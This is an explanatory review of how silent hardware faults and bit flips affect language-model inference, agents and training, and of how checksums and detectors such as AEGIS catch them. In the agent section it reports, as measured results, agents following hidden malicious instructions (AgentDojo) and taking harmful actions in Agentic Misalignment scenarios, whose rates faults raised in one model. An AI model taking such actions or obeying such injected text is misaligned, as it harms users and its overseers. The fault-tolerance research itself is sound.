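Mixture-of-experts models have an additional sensitive part, the router, which chooses the sub-networks that process each token. Sun and colleagues flipped two bits of a router weight during translation. This changed the choice of experts in 78.6% of cases, and in about half of those at least one output token also changed. Random faults rarely hit the router because it contains less than 0.1% of the parameters. Most of the other weights belong to experts that are inactive for any given token, which can make these models less sensitive to memory faults. In Huang and colleagues' test on ARC, weight faults lowered the score of a mixture-of-experts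 version of Phi by 0.7 points and that of the ordinary version by 1.4. Sun and colleagues, however, found their mixture-of-experts model slightly less resilient than the ordinary one on multiple-choice questions.

### Faults in the program around the model

Experiments that flip bits only in weights or activations miss faults in the rest of the program. For instance, a GPU also calculates memory addresses, and a wrong address can make it fetch the wrong data or crash. To include such faults, Chai, Liu and colleagues flipped bits in the values that individual GPU instructions used while six small language models ran (*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, 2026).

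One fault caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. If each fault acted independently, eight faults would cause trouble in

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 86%

of runs, so the faults seem to have added up without making each other much worse. Crashes were more common than silent errors. Instructions that work with integers, which often calculate addresses, mainly caused crashes, and floating-point instructions more often caused silent errors.

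Chai and colleagues examined 200 silent errors and attributed 89% to wrong numbers and 11% to wrong addresses. In one case, a flipped bit changed an intermediate value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷, and later calculations carried the error into the output. The top exponent bit was again the most dangerous. Flipping it in a 32-bit value caused a silent error in about 24% of runs with GPT2 and Llama 3.2, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits.

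The results support the idea that normalisation dampens errors. When a fault changed the result of a normalisation step, the model's output was wrong less than 2% of the time in most cases. The output layer was the most sensitive part, with an error rate above 18% in the smallest Qwen3 model. But the first block was sometimes more sensitive than the last ones, and in the larger Llama 3.2 model it had the highest error rate, close to 30%. Engineers would need to test their own model before deciding which blocks to protect.

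### Long answers and large models

An error has more time to spread in a long answer. Sun and colleagues found that faults lowered scores by an average of 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on tasks that require written answers, relative to each model's fault-free score. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with two flipped bits in a weight. In one example from GSM8K, a plus sign in an intermediate step became a minus sign, and the model carried the mistake through to the final answer.

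Written reasoning can also let the model recover from errors. When Sun and colleagues introduced calculation errors only while the model wrote out its reasoning, the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed. Faulty weights did more harm because they also affected the final answer, but accuracy still fell less than when the model had to answer without reasoning.

Chai and colleagues, however, found GSM8K relatively robust. Some of their models still gave the correct answer about 60% of the time after eight faults, while text summaries deteriorated much faster. The studies are hard to compare because Chai and colleagues used a single question that each model normally answered correctly, and most of their faults affected one instruction once. Sun and colleagues used more questions, and their largest losses came from weights that stayed wrong throughout the answer.

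Sun and colleagues found no clear effect of model size when they compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Chai and colleagues found that the larger model in each of three families crashed less often and had fewer changed outputs overall, but was less reliable on GSM8K. All of these comparisons used the same number of faults for each model. A larger model uses more memory and does more calculations per answer, so it would probably encounter more faults on the same hardware.

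### Fluent answers that are wrong

Sun and colleagues sorted wrong GSM8K answers into two groups: distorted answers, which contained repeated or meaningless tokens, and subtly wrong ones. Subtle errors were more common in most tests, but two flipped bits in a weight distorted 13.28% of outputs, compared with about 1% for calculation errors. That 13.28% is close to the 12.5% chance that two random flips in a 16-bit number include the top exponent bit. Flips that affected only fraction bits never produced a distorted answer.

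In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of bad output: meaningless tokens, a drift into another language, fluent text with faulty logic, and answers that stop too early. They flipped a fixed fraction of all the bits in the weights, rather than introducing one fault per run. Most bad answers were fluent but illogical at low flip rates and meaningless tokens at high rates. The change was abrupt in programming tasks, where all the bad answers were meaningless tokens once the rate went above one bit in a billion.

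A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. Flipping one bit in a billion would change about 112 of them, including about seven top exponent bits, so a collapse at that rate is not surprising. The lowest rate tested, one in a trillion, would change a bit in only about one run in ten, so most of the faulty logic at that rate was probably the model's ordinary mistakes.

This makes a silent fault hard to recognise from a single answer. If the help desk's chatbot quotes the wrong refund, the cause could be a faulty chip, the model itself or a software bug. *Ekka* (2026) describes how bugs in the software that runs language models can silently make answers worse.

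### When the model controls other software

An agent is a program that lets a language model act through tools, passes the results back to it, and repeats this until the task is done. A wrong output can therefore cause a wrong action, but the model may get a chance to correct the error. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 2,400 clean runs with more than 4,300 in which two random bits of one weight were wrong throughout. The 6,814 runs covered 218 tasks and three models of 27 to 30 billion parameters.

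The fault lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on HomeBench, which asks for commands to household devices, from 75.6% to 71.4%. The average length of its output rose by 51.3%, from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Most of this increase came from a few runs in which the model repeated a single token until it reached the length limit. Across all three benchmarks, such runs accounted for 96% of the extra output. An operator who pays for computing time could therefore notice the fault through a higher bill, even though most tasks still succeed.

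In AgentDojo, a test with several rounds of tool use, some agents noticed that a malformed tool call had not worked as intended, or compared it with the tool's specification, and then sent a correct one. None recovered from runaway repetition.

| Model | Runs with runaway repetition | Recovered | Rate of malformed tool calls | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% |
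| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

The benchmark partly explains the zeros, because it ends a run when the model produces no valid action. Restarting the agent might not help much, though, because the faulty weight would still be there. Most random flips do little, so the 61.4% for Qwen3.8-27B is hard to attribute to them, and some of those calls were probably malformed for other reasons.

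A few faults produced valid commands with the wrong content. In Rubey and colleagues' examples, an agent misread a number, changed a transaction without justification, or reported a problem to the wrong person. Checking a command's format wouldn't catch these errors.

AgentDojo also measures how often an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the text it processes. On average, random faults changed this rate by no more than 1.6 percentage points in any of the three models. Deliberately chosen bit flips can do more harm than random ones.

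The third benchmark, Agentic Misalignment, places the model in scenarios where it could take a harmful action. With faults, the rate of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% in Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 5.6% to 3.4% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 5.6% to 4.5% in Granite4.1-30B. Even without faults, an agent's behavior varies between runs. If the runs were independent, it would take about 235 clean and 235 faulty runs for a difference as large as the one in Qwen3.6-27B to be two standard errors from zero. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from this ordinary variation.

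## What does a silent fault do to training?

A single calculation error by a chip during training can change the model's parameters and so affect every later step, whereas the same error in a finished chatbot affects only the answer it is producing. Suppose the help desk's company trains its own language model on 1,000 GPUs, each with a full copy of the model, and one GPU gets a number wrong.

### One wrong number in a training step

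A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model processes its examples and the program computes the loss. A wrong activation here distorts a few predictions. Tyagi and colleagues point out that the program discards activations after use, so the wrong value doesn't outlast the step. It can still affect the parameters through the gradients, which the program calculates from saved activations.

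The backward pass computes the gradients, working back from the loss to the first layer. An error in a weight's gradient goes directly into the update. Xia and colleagues explain that gradients are also more exposed to bit flips than weights are, because they are usually much smaller. A bfloat16 weight of 0.5 becomes enormous only if its top exponent bit flips. A gradient of about one in a million (2⁻²⁰) has two vulnerable bits: flipping the top exponent bit raises it to about 3 × 10³², and flipping the other multiplies it by 65,536.

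The GPUs then average their gradients. Averaging over 1,000 copies of the model makes a small error harmless, but an error of 10¹⁹ still moves the average by 10¹⁶. Every copy receives the same wrong average, so the copies still match after the update.

Clipping limits the length (the norm) of the averaged gradient, but the update still follows the wrong gradient. In a case Altenbernd and colleagues describe, the norm is infinite, so the program divides the clipping limit by infinity and multiplies every gradient by the result, zero. This discards the work all 1,000 GPUs did for that step, although earlier gradients still move the parameters.

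Those earlier gradients are part of the optimiser's stored state. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each parameter. With typical settings, a new gradient g changes them to

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g,

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²,

and the parameter then moves by an amount proportional to m/√v. (This leaves out some small corrections.)

Suppose a parameter's gradient is steady at 1, so that m and v are both 1, and a fault makes the gradient 1,000 for a single step. Then m rises to about 101 and v to about 1,001, and the parameter moves 3.2 times as far as usual. Dividing by √v prevents a much larger jump. But m takes a few dozen steps to return to normal, and by then the fault has pushed the parameter as far as about 32 ordinary steps would. v stays high for much longer, which makes the parameter learn too slowly, and it takes about 5,800 steps to regain half its normal speed.

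If v becomes infinite, it stays infinite, and the parameter never changes again. Altenbernd and colleagues saw training stall completely this way when they switched off clipping.

### Why a small disturbance can outlast a large one

Xia and colleagues compared faults in different parts of two small language models, with 124 and 135 million parameters. In 1% of the training steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values. The faults that caused the largest jumps in the loss did not leave the largest difference at the end of training.

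In these experiments, faults in attention's queries and keys left the largest final difference in loss. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to give every token a set of weights that add up to one, then uses these weights to average the values. A fault in the values can make the result abnormally large, so the loss jumps, but later steps without a fault remove most of the difference. A fault in a query or key changes only the weights, so the result is still an average of valid values and has a normal size. The loss therefore barely moves, but the gradients come from a model that was attending to the wrong tokens.

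The pattern also appeared when Xia and colleagues tried another layer, a lower fault rate and a different number of corrupted values. But each run lasted only about 800 to 950 steps, with faults scattered through it, so the difference might have faded later.

Stored state can also delay the harm. By 2023, engineers knew that a very large value in an optimiser's averages could disturb training for thousands of steps without an obvious anomaly. The same can happen in batch normalisation, a technique common in image networks, which keeps a running average of each activation's variance for use after training. During training, the layer uses the variance of the current examples instead, so the loss looks normal even if the stored average is wrong, and the damage appears only when somebody tests the model. If each step keeps 99% of the old average, a variance of 10¹⁰ that should be 1 takes about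 2,300 steps to fade. (Large language models mostly use other kinds of normalisation, which don't keep this average.)

### Which bits and calculations matter most?

Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They first flipped one bit position at a time in the smallest model, in about one step out of ten, for 1,000 steps. Only some exponent bits had a measurable effect. Flips that changed a bfloat16 number by a factor of 16 or less made no clear difference. Changes by a factor of 256 or 65,536 raised the loss, and flipping any of the three highest exponent bits produced NaN.

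The second test compared faults in the forward and backward passes. The gradient norm before clipping was normally about 2. Faults in the backward pass raised it to between 10² and 10¹⁹ in some runs and to infinity in others, while faults in the forward pass never caused such spikes. The jump from 10¹⁹ to infinity is probably due to overflow, because computing the norm involves squaring the gradients, and the square of anything above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

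Forward faults had almost no measurable effect on the final loss in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiment, which seems to conflict with the lasting damage from wrong queries and keys in Xia and colleagues' models. Altenbernd and colleagues' experiment may have been too noisy to show similar damage. Its clean runs started from different random parameters and varied by about 0.006, enough to hide a lasting change of a few thousandths. Such a change would stand out in Xia and colleagues' experiment, where clean runs ended within 0.0005 of each other.

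The harm a fault does to training depends heavily on how often it recurs. After 1,000 steps without faults, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30. The loss was 7.38 with a damaging fault at every step, 4.77 with one in every ten steps, 4.33 with one in 100, and 4.30 with one in 1,000. The model can largely recover if it gets enough clean steps between faults.

In longer runs of 10,000 steps, a fault began about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. The faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 in the 60-million-parameter model, from 3.25 to 3.37 in the 350-million-parameter model and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. Runs without faults reached these higher losses 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

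These figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because Altenbernd and colleagues chose the most sensitive calculations and bits that do a lot of damage. They also used a single GPU, so the experiments didn't include averaging across copies, and even the longest runs covered only a tenth of the planned training schedule. The smallest model had about 100 faults in under three hours. ByteDance's detector found one incident in about two million GPU-hours. (A GPU that is already defective can go wrong far more often than that average, though.)

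### Training on machines with real defects

Ma and colleagues trained models on 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests, so they did not have to choose realistic faults themselves. They paired each server with a healthy one and gave both the same model, data and order of operations. Healthy servers produced identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defective hardware.

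They first compared the output of each attention layer and each feed-forward layer (which processes each token separately) in the forward and backward passes. After each comparison they replaced the defective server's output with the correct one so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 servers produced errors. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values in the forward attention output were wrong, compared with 0.5% on the next worst and fewer than two in 100,000 on the rest. On some servers the errors came in bursts separated by long periods without any. A few errors were up to trillions of times the correct value, but this can happen just because the correct value is close to zero.

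The second comparison covered whole training steps. Ma and colleagues let errors build up within a step, compared the gradients, and then copied the healthy server's parameters to the defective one. The gradients never differed by more than 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm. Fifteen servers are too few to rule out extremes such as a norm of 10¹⁹, but the results suggest that most real defects add mild noise. Tung and colleagues' circuit simulation, in which exponent bits were the least likely to change, also supports this.

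Finally, Ma and colleagues let the healthy and defective servers train without any correction. The loss curves were nearly identical, but the parameters drifted apart. One defective server made no errors for the first 450 steps, and its model matched the healthy one exactly until then. After the first errors, its parameters diverged quickly. Most of the defective servers drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that errors mainly trigger the drift, which training then magnifies. Drift alone doesn't mean that a model is worse, since changing the order of the data would also change the parameters.

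Mistral-7B, an existing language model, was fine-tuned on sets of multiple-choice questions, on a healthy server and on defective ones. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the model from the healthy server scored 90.8%. Shuffling the training data differently on the same server gave 89.5% and changed 6.7% of the answers. Fourteen of the defective servers produced models that scored between 89.7% and 90.8%, with at most 6.2% of the answers changed, so their defects affected the results no more than reshuffling the data did.

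The model from the remaining server scored zero on its test of four-option questions. Guessing would get about a quarter of them right, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers. The loss had also spiked on two other servers, where training had time to recover, but on this server a spike came near the end. This server produced normal models for a mathematics test and a science test.

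Most cases were harder to judge. On the mathematics test, one faulty server's model scored 34.5%, while the healthy server's model scored 37.2%. Reshuffling the data changed the score by only 1.6 points, but Ma and colleagues tried just one reshuffle, so the 2.7-point gap between the servers could still be chance.

### When is training most vulnerable?

The same defect can ruin one training job without harming another. Ma and colleagues relate the damage to how steeply the loss changes around the current parameters, because a small change in the parameters does more harm where the loss is steep.

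Settings that make training less stable make hardware errors more dangerous. With a moderate step size, a model trained on a defective server often ends with almost the same loss as one trained on a healthy server. At ten times that step size, loss spikes become more severe and training may never recover. Making the optimiser's average v cover more past steps can have a similar effect. Training is more vulnerable during the warm-up period, when the program gradually increases the step size, than afterwards.

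Whether a fault affects training can also depend on model size, partly because a larger model may load the chip more heavily or use circuits that a smaller one leaves idle. A server can train a small model correctly and then produce NaN when it trains a wider one, so a successful trial with a small model is weak evidence that the hardware is sound. Skipping the steps that contain NaN may not save the run, because the other steps may still contain very large but finite gradients.

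### Ten runs from one checkpoint

Zheng and colleagues describe a confusing silent fault in a training job at ByteDance. Engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the third and fourth, which made the engineers suspect the hardware. Spikes returned in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, but at completely different steps from the earlier ones, whereas a software bug would normally cause them at a consistent point. The engineers stopped the job, took the suspect machines offline and confirmed that one had a defective GPU.

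Six of the ten runs had a spike. If every run had a 60% chance of a spike, two runs in a row would be clean 16% of the time, so engineers who repeated the job only twice could have decided the problem was gone.

Smaller errors may not produce a spike. Zheng and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the values in a model's calculations, by 1% in one run and by 10% in another, and compared the loss with that of an unmodified run over about 6,000 steps. The difference was below 0.1 at first and became harder to see as training continued. They did not test the effect of one very large error.

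In recordings of individual values on defective GPUs, the first wrong value appeared long before the loss changed. An engineer who sees a spike in the loss therefore can't assume that the checkpoint saved just before it is uncorrupted. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a defect visibly affects the loss in only one step out of 10,000, ten or more checkpoints may already be corrupt by the time anyone notices.

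### Is the finished model worse?

A normal loss curve is weak evidence of a correct run because the loss is an average over many tokens. Suppose a fault damages the model's knowledge of a rare subject that accounts for one token in 10,000. If the loss on those tokens rises by 5, the model will predict them very poorly, but the average loss will rise by only 0.0005. The researchers in these experiments could compare each faulty run with a clean one, but a company that trains a large model only once has no clean run for comparison.

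Xia and colleagues' tests on models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters show that faults can change a model's behaviour more than the loss suggests. They corrupted ten values at a time, about once per step, for roughly 800 steps. The final loss rose by only about 0.02, but on new text the models' most likely next token differed from the clean models' in 6% to 7% of positions. When they protected the runs against faults, it differed in about 1%. A different token isn't always worse, but perplexity on the new text also rose.

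Both models were trained on only about 100 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a commercial model's training data. Tyagi and colleagues simulated permanent and intermittent faults in 7,664 training runs, which averaged about an hour and a half of computing time. They found that models resist rare faults but can diverge at moderate fault rates in some circuits and number formats. None of these experiments compares commercial-scale models trained for months with and without silent faults.

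Researchers therefore know little about how silent faults affect a finished model's reasoning or its response to later preference training. Since most of the incidents ByteDance detected caused no visible failure, companies without a similar detector have probably released models trained with undetected errors. Most of those errors may have mattered no more than a different ordering of the training data, but a company can't confirm that from its loss curve.

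## How can a wrong computation be caught while the model runs?

The loss curve can look normal while a GPU makes errors, so operators also need to check the calculations themselves. Memory already has some protection from error-correcting code (ECC), which stores check bits with the data, commonly 8 for every 64 data bits. Each check bit records whether a group of the data bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. When a bit flips, the groups that contain it no longer match their check bits, and the pattern of mismatches shows which bit to flip back.

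The most common version of error-correcting code (ECC) corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but Altenbernd and colleagues note that it is ineffective against three or more. ECC can't catch a result that was already wrong when it reached memory. The protection can also fail, as it did in a ByteDance GPU whose memory changed one bit of a saved value without reporting an error. Links between GPUs have similar safeguards, which may be why Lei and colleagues traced silent errors to calculation and memory but never to communication.

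### Doing everything twice

An operator could run every calculation on two devices and compare the results. This works for any kind of calculation, but the help desk's company would need 2,000 GPUs instead of 1,000. If the two results disagree, the operator can't tell from them which is right, and adding a third copy for a majority vote would bring the total to 3,000. At ByteDance's rate of one detected incident in about two million GPU-hours, duplication would use about two million extra GPU-hours for each incident.

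A single device can check a computation by repeating it, but a permanent fault may produce the same error twice. *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (Huang and Abraham, 1984) mentions an older method that avoids this by shifting the inputs by some binary places before the second run, so that a broken circuit affects a different digit. This still doubles the computing time on a busy processor. Huang and Abraham looked for a method that needed much less extra computation for matrix operations, even if it worked for little else.

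### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. The order in which we group matrix multiplications doesn't change the result, so

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side adds up the rows of the finished product. The right side reaches the same totals without using the product, because it adds up the rows of B first and then multiplies by A. For example, with semicolons separating the rows, take

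A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50].

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. The right side is therefore 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 for the first row and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93 for the second. The rows of the product give the same totals, 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93.

A similar test checks the columns. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, so the columns of the product should add up to 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. Suppose a fault changes the 50 to 54.

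| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 54 | 97 | 93 |
| Column total | 62 | 76 | | |
| Expected total | 62 | 72 | | |

Row 2 and column 2 each add up to 4 more than they should, so the error is in the entry where they meet. Subtracting 4 from that entry restores its correct value of 50.

*V-ABFT* (2026) uses a method that locates the error from the rows alone, provided each row has at most one error. It adds a second total that weights each entry by its column number. For row 2, this total should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but the faulty row gives 43 + 2 × 54 = 151. The weighted total is 8 too high and the plain total is 4 too high, so the error is in column 8/4 = 2.

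The checksum needs little arithmetic. Multiplying two matrices of size 4,096 by 4,096 takes 4,096³ multiplications, and A(B**1**) takes only 4,096². But the GPU also needs time to read the matrices and add up their entries. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 6% to 13% when they checked the linear layers of language models this way (*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, 2026).

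Errors can also cancel. If one entry in a row is 4 too high and another is 4 too low, the row total is right, though both column totals are wrong. Four errors at the corners of a rectangle can cancel in both the rows and the columns. Huang and Abraham prove that the full test detects any one, two or three wrong entries, but it can reliably correct only one. This correction would have failed on the runs of four wrong values from the faulty ByteDance GPU, so detecting the error and repeating the calculation is usually more practical.

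The test also can't detect a wrong input. If A already contains a wrong number when the multiplication starts, that number enters both sides of the equation, so they still match.

### Why rounding hides errors in bfloat16

Computers round most results, so the two sides of the test differ slightly even on a working chip. Huang and Abraham therefore allowed a small tolerance. This works well for precise formats but less well for bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three decimal digits.

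Suppose a row of the product has 4,096 entries, some positive and some negative, each about 100 in size. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.5, so rounding changes each entry by up to 0.25. These changes typically add up to about 9 over the whole row, so an error of 4 in a single entry would be indistinguishable from rounding.

The classical tolerance is proportional to Ku, where K is the number of products summed in each entry and u is the format's relative rounding error. *Calibrating the Checksum* explains that the formula is valid only if Ku is at most 0.01. With K = 4,096, Ku is about 0.0005 for 32-bit numbers (float32) but about 32 for bfloat16, so the formula gives no usable tolerance for bfloat16.

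The paper instead measures the noise by running 20,000 fault-free multiplications on one GPU, which gives about 80 million row differences. It extrapolates from the largest of these to a threshold that should cause one false alarm per million multiplications. With this threshold, the test caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits and 78% of flipped signs, but only 5% of flips in the upper fraction bits and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest ones. The detector missed the 90% target for exponent bits, which the paper had set before collecting any data.

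Two earlier versions of the test missed errors. The first added all the row totals into one number before comparing, and missed every flip of a sign or fraction bit in 1,800 samples. Another treated differences that were no longer finite numbers as clean, because comparing them with the threshold returned "false", so the most extreme errors passed.

Suppose each of 1,000 GPUs does 1,000 large multiplications per training step. A rate of one false alarm per million multiplications would then produce an average of about one false alarm per step.

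### Adding up the numbers before rounding

GPU matrix circuits multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in float32, and they round each entry to bfloat16 only at the end. The usual checksum adds up the rounded entries. ByteDance's detector, AEGIS, reduces the noise by adding up the float32 values before rounding. In the example above, this would bring the noise well below 1, so an error of 4 would be easy to see.

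Lei and colleagues tested the difference by injecting errors about as large as the ordinary noise in the float32 checksum. The float32 version caught nearly all of them and the bfloat16 version almost none. An error had to be roughly 10,000 times larger before the bfloat16 version became equally reliable. In production, too, every confirmed detection by checksum came from float32 sums. (A sum taken before rounding can't cover a mistake in the rounding itself or in writing the result to memory.)

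### A test for attention

AEGIS has a separate test for attention. Let P hold the attention weights, with one row for each token, and let V hold the values. The output is O = PV, and each row of P adds up to 1. In the backward pass, the program starts from dO, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output, and computes the gradient for the values:

dV = PᵀdO.

Here Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped, so each of its columns adds up to 1. In symbols, **1**ᵀPᵀ = **1**ᵀ. Adding up the columns of dV therefore gives

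**1**ᵀdV = **1**ᵀPᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO.

The column sums of dV and dO must agree whatever the attention weights are. Suppose two tokens have weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), and dO has one column with entries 1 and 2. Then dV has entries 0.7 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.5 and 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.5, so dV and dO both sum to 3. If a fault changes the 0.3 to 0.8, the second entry of dV becomes 2 and its sum rises to 3.5.

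The test can also detect errors outside this multiplication. FlashAttention, the program that most large models use for attention, stores one normalising total for each row in the forward pass instead of storing P. In the backward pass, it recalculates the scores and uses the stored totals to turn them into weights. If the scores are wrong in only one of the two passes, the weights don't add up to 1 and the test can detect the error.

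Checking the sum of dV won't catch a wrong query or key that enters both passes, because the weights will be wrong but still add up to 1. For instance, if the first token's weights change to (0.2, 0.8), dV becomes 1 and 2, which still sum to 3. Faults in queries and keys did the most lasting damage in Xia and colleagues' training experiments, so attention needs other checks too, such as a checksum on the multiplication that produces the queries and keys.

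### Comparing results that training computes twice anyway

Large models have too many activations to keep in memory, so many training programs discard some of them after the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. If the software keeps the order of operations the same, the two results must match bit for bit.

AEGIS reduces each result to a short fingerprint and compares the two fingerprints. Each bit of the fingerprint is 1 if an odd number of values have a 1 in that position, so any single flipped bit changes the fingerprint, but two flips in the same position cancel. The comparison needs no tolerance for rounding and works for normalisation and other operations that have no simple checksum. An early error usually carries through to later results, so AEGIS takes a fingerprint only at the end of each chain of operations.

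This method found 12 of the 18 incidents in ByteDance's deployment, while the checksums and their associated warnings found six. The comparison is slightly unfair to the checksums, because AEGIS applied them only to a sample of operations. Some training jobs recompute very little and so depend more on checksums.

### Confirming an alarm later

A checksum difference may be ordinary rounding noise, so AEGIS saves a small part of the calculation to check again. For most multiplications, this is the input row with the largest discrepancy and the matching row of the result. The GPU later recomputes the result row and compares the two versions bit by bit. AEGIS reports an error only if they differ.

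The repeats mostly run when a GPU would otherwise be idle. In large jobs, different GPUs often hold different layers of the model, and each sometimes has to wait for data from the others. AEGIS uses these gaps, plus a short fixed period at the end of each step. It also adjusts its tolerance to limit the number of repeats, typically doubling it after a suspicious difference and halving it after a quiet period.

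This design can miss a defect that produces the same wrong answer every time, because such a defect passes any test that compares two runs on the same GPU. Lei and colleagues report that all their incidents were irregular, but a detector that relies mainly on disagreement between runs will tend to find irregular faults. Some GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' study went wrong in every replay.

AEGIS has one signal that doesn't depend on repetition. At the end of each step, it compares the checksum differences of GPUs that do the same operation on different data, and warns if one GPU's difference is far above the rest, for example a million times the 90th percentile. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs that engineers later confirmed as faulty, and six from the GPU mentioned earlier whose fault nobody could reproduce. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common,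 and were probably false alarms.

### How much did AEGIS catch, and at what cost?

Lei and colleagues tested AEGIS on eight machines with a history of silent errors, running a training task ten times on each. AEGIS detected errors on all eight, but none of its methods did so alone. The result is encouraging but doesn't prove near-perfect detection, since a detector that finds only 69% of faulty machines would still catch all eight about one time in 20. AEGIS may also have first identified some of these machines as faulty, which would make the test easier.

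Engineers looked for missed faults by replaying whole training tasks and investigating unexplained crashes, but found only the one GPU with errors outside the model's main layers. AEGIS also raised a useful alarm when a software bug overwrote part of the memory, even though the hardware was sound.

With sampling, AEGIS slowed production training by 0.86%, equivalent to losing about nine of the help desk company's 1,000 GPUs. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs without sampling, the average slowdown was at most 1.61% with row checksums and 2.35% with row and column checksums.

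Sampling works because defective GPUs tend to make repeated errors. If AEGIS checked one operation in ten, it would have only a 10% chance of catching a single error but an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20. Any earlier errors it missed would already be in the model.

### Limits on the size of a number

A program can save time by checking only whether each number has a plausible size. Ranger, a method that predates today's large language models, records the normal range of a layer's activations and limits later values to that range. Suppose a layer's activations normally lie between −8 and 8, and a flipped bit produces 32,768. Ranger would reduce this to 8, which is still wrong but does far less damage in the next layer. It can't correct an error that stays within the range, and it may alter a correct but unusually large activation. Dr. DNA, a later method that Altenbernd and colleagues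 describe in their training study, checks for changes in the whole distribution of activations and adjusts its limits as the model runs.

Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues calculate a limit from the inputs of each multiplication, so they don't need a record of normal values. Each entry of a product comes from one row of A and one column of B, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that

|entry| ≤ (length of the row) × (length of the column).

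In the earlier example, the second row of A is (3, 4), with length 5, and the second column of B is (6, 8), with length 10. The entry can't exceed 5 × 10 = 50, so 54 must be wrong. The check works unusually well here because the row and column point in the same direction, which is the only case where the correct entry equals the limit. For a random row and column of 4,096 numbers, each about 1 in size, the limit is 4,096 but a typical entry is only about 64. In practice, the limit is even looser because the longest row and the longest column set a single limit for the whole matrix.

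Even so, this limit performed almost as well as the checksum method V-ABFT in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It retained 99% of V-ABFT's detection capability, slowed the models by less than 5% and raised no false alarms in fault-free runs. The two methods may have performed similarly because V-ABFT's thresholds were also loose. Both caught the enormous errors caused by flipped exponent bits but missed many small errors that still changed the answer.

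The limit did much worse on the router in a mixture-of-experts model, where it retained only 55% of the checksum's detection capability. A small error can change which expert the router picks, so a check that detects only very large values isn't enough. Tests with random bit flips may also overstate how well the method works, because Tung and colleagues' circuit simulation suggests that real defects rarely change exponent bits.

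### Ignoring errors that don't matter

*ReaLM* aims to reduce the energy spent on correcting errors rather than on detecting them. It considers chips that multiply 8-bit integers. Adding the products involves no rounding, so a checksum can detect even the smallest error. But most small errors are harmless, so correcting all of them wastes energy.

ReaLM therefore starts a recovery only when errors are large or frequent enough to affect the model. As *Calibrating the Checksum* describes, it tunes its thresholds to allow perplexity to rise by 0.3 or accuracy to fall by 0.5%. Selective recovery is most useful when a chip runs at a low voltage, which saves energy but makes errors more common. *ReaLM* reports up to 35.83% better energy efficiency than existing methods. But the right thresholds depend on the model and the task, and an operator looking for defective chips would want harmless errors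 reported too.

### Repeating a suspicious training step

During training, a program can also look for the effects of a fault in the parameter updates. Altenbernd and colleagues, in their training study, measure the root-mean-square size of the update in each group of parameters and call the largest of these R. A sudden change in R often came just before a rise in the loss. Their detector raises an alarm if

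ΔR > μ/(α√ΔG),

where ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, μ is the average change during warm-up, ΔG is the increase in the gradient norm, and α sets the sensitivity. With their choice of α = 0.05, the threshold is 10μ if the norm rises by 4 and 2μ if it rises by 100. The detector also raises an alarm if the norm is infinite or NaN.

After an alarm, the program repeats the step. A healthy chip should produce the same unusual update again, which shows that the data or the model caused it. If the second update is normal, the program keeps that one. Repeating steps this way restored the final loss to its fault-free value, to two decimal places, in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The detector slowed training by about 1% or less and raised no false alarms in fault-free runs.

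These tests favoured the detector, because Altenbernd and colleagues used especially damaging faults and switched them off during the repeated step. A permanent defect could corrupt the repeated step too. The formula also can't flag a step in which the gradient norm is finite but doesn't rise, so it may miss a fault that pushes the parameters in the wrong direction. The method's advantage is that it doesn't need a separate test for each kind of operation.

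In a job with many GPUs, each one could run the detector before they pool their gradients. This would identify the faulty device and protect the others. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it.
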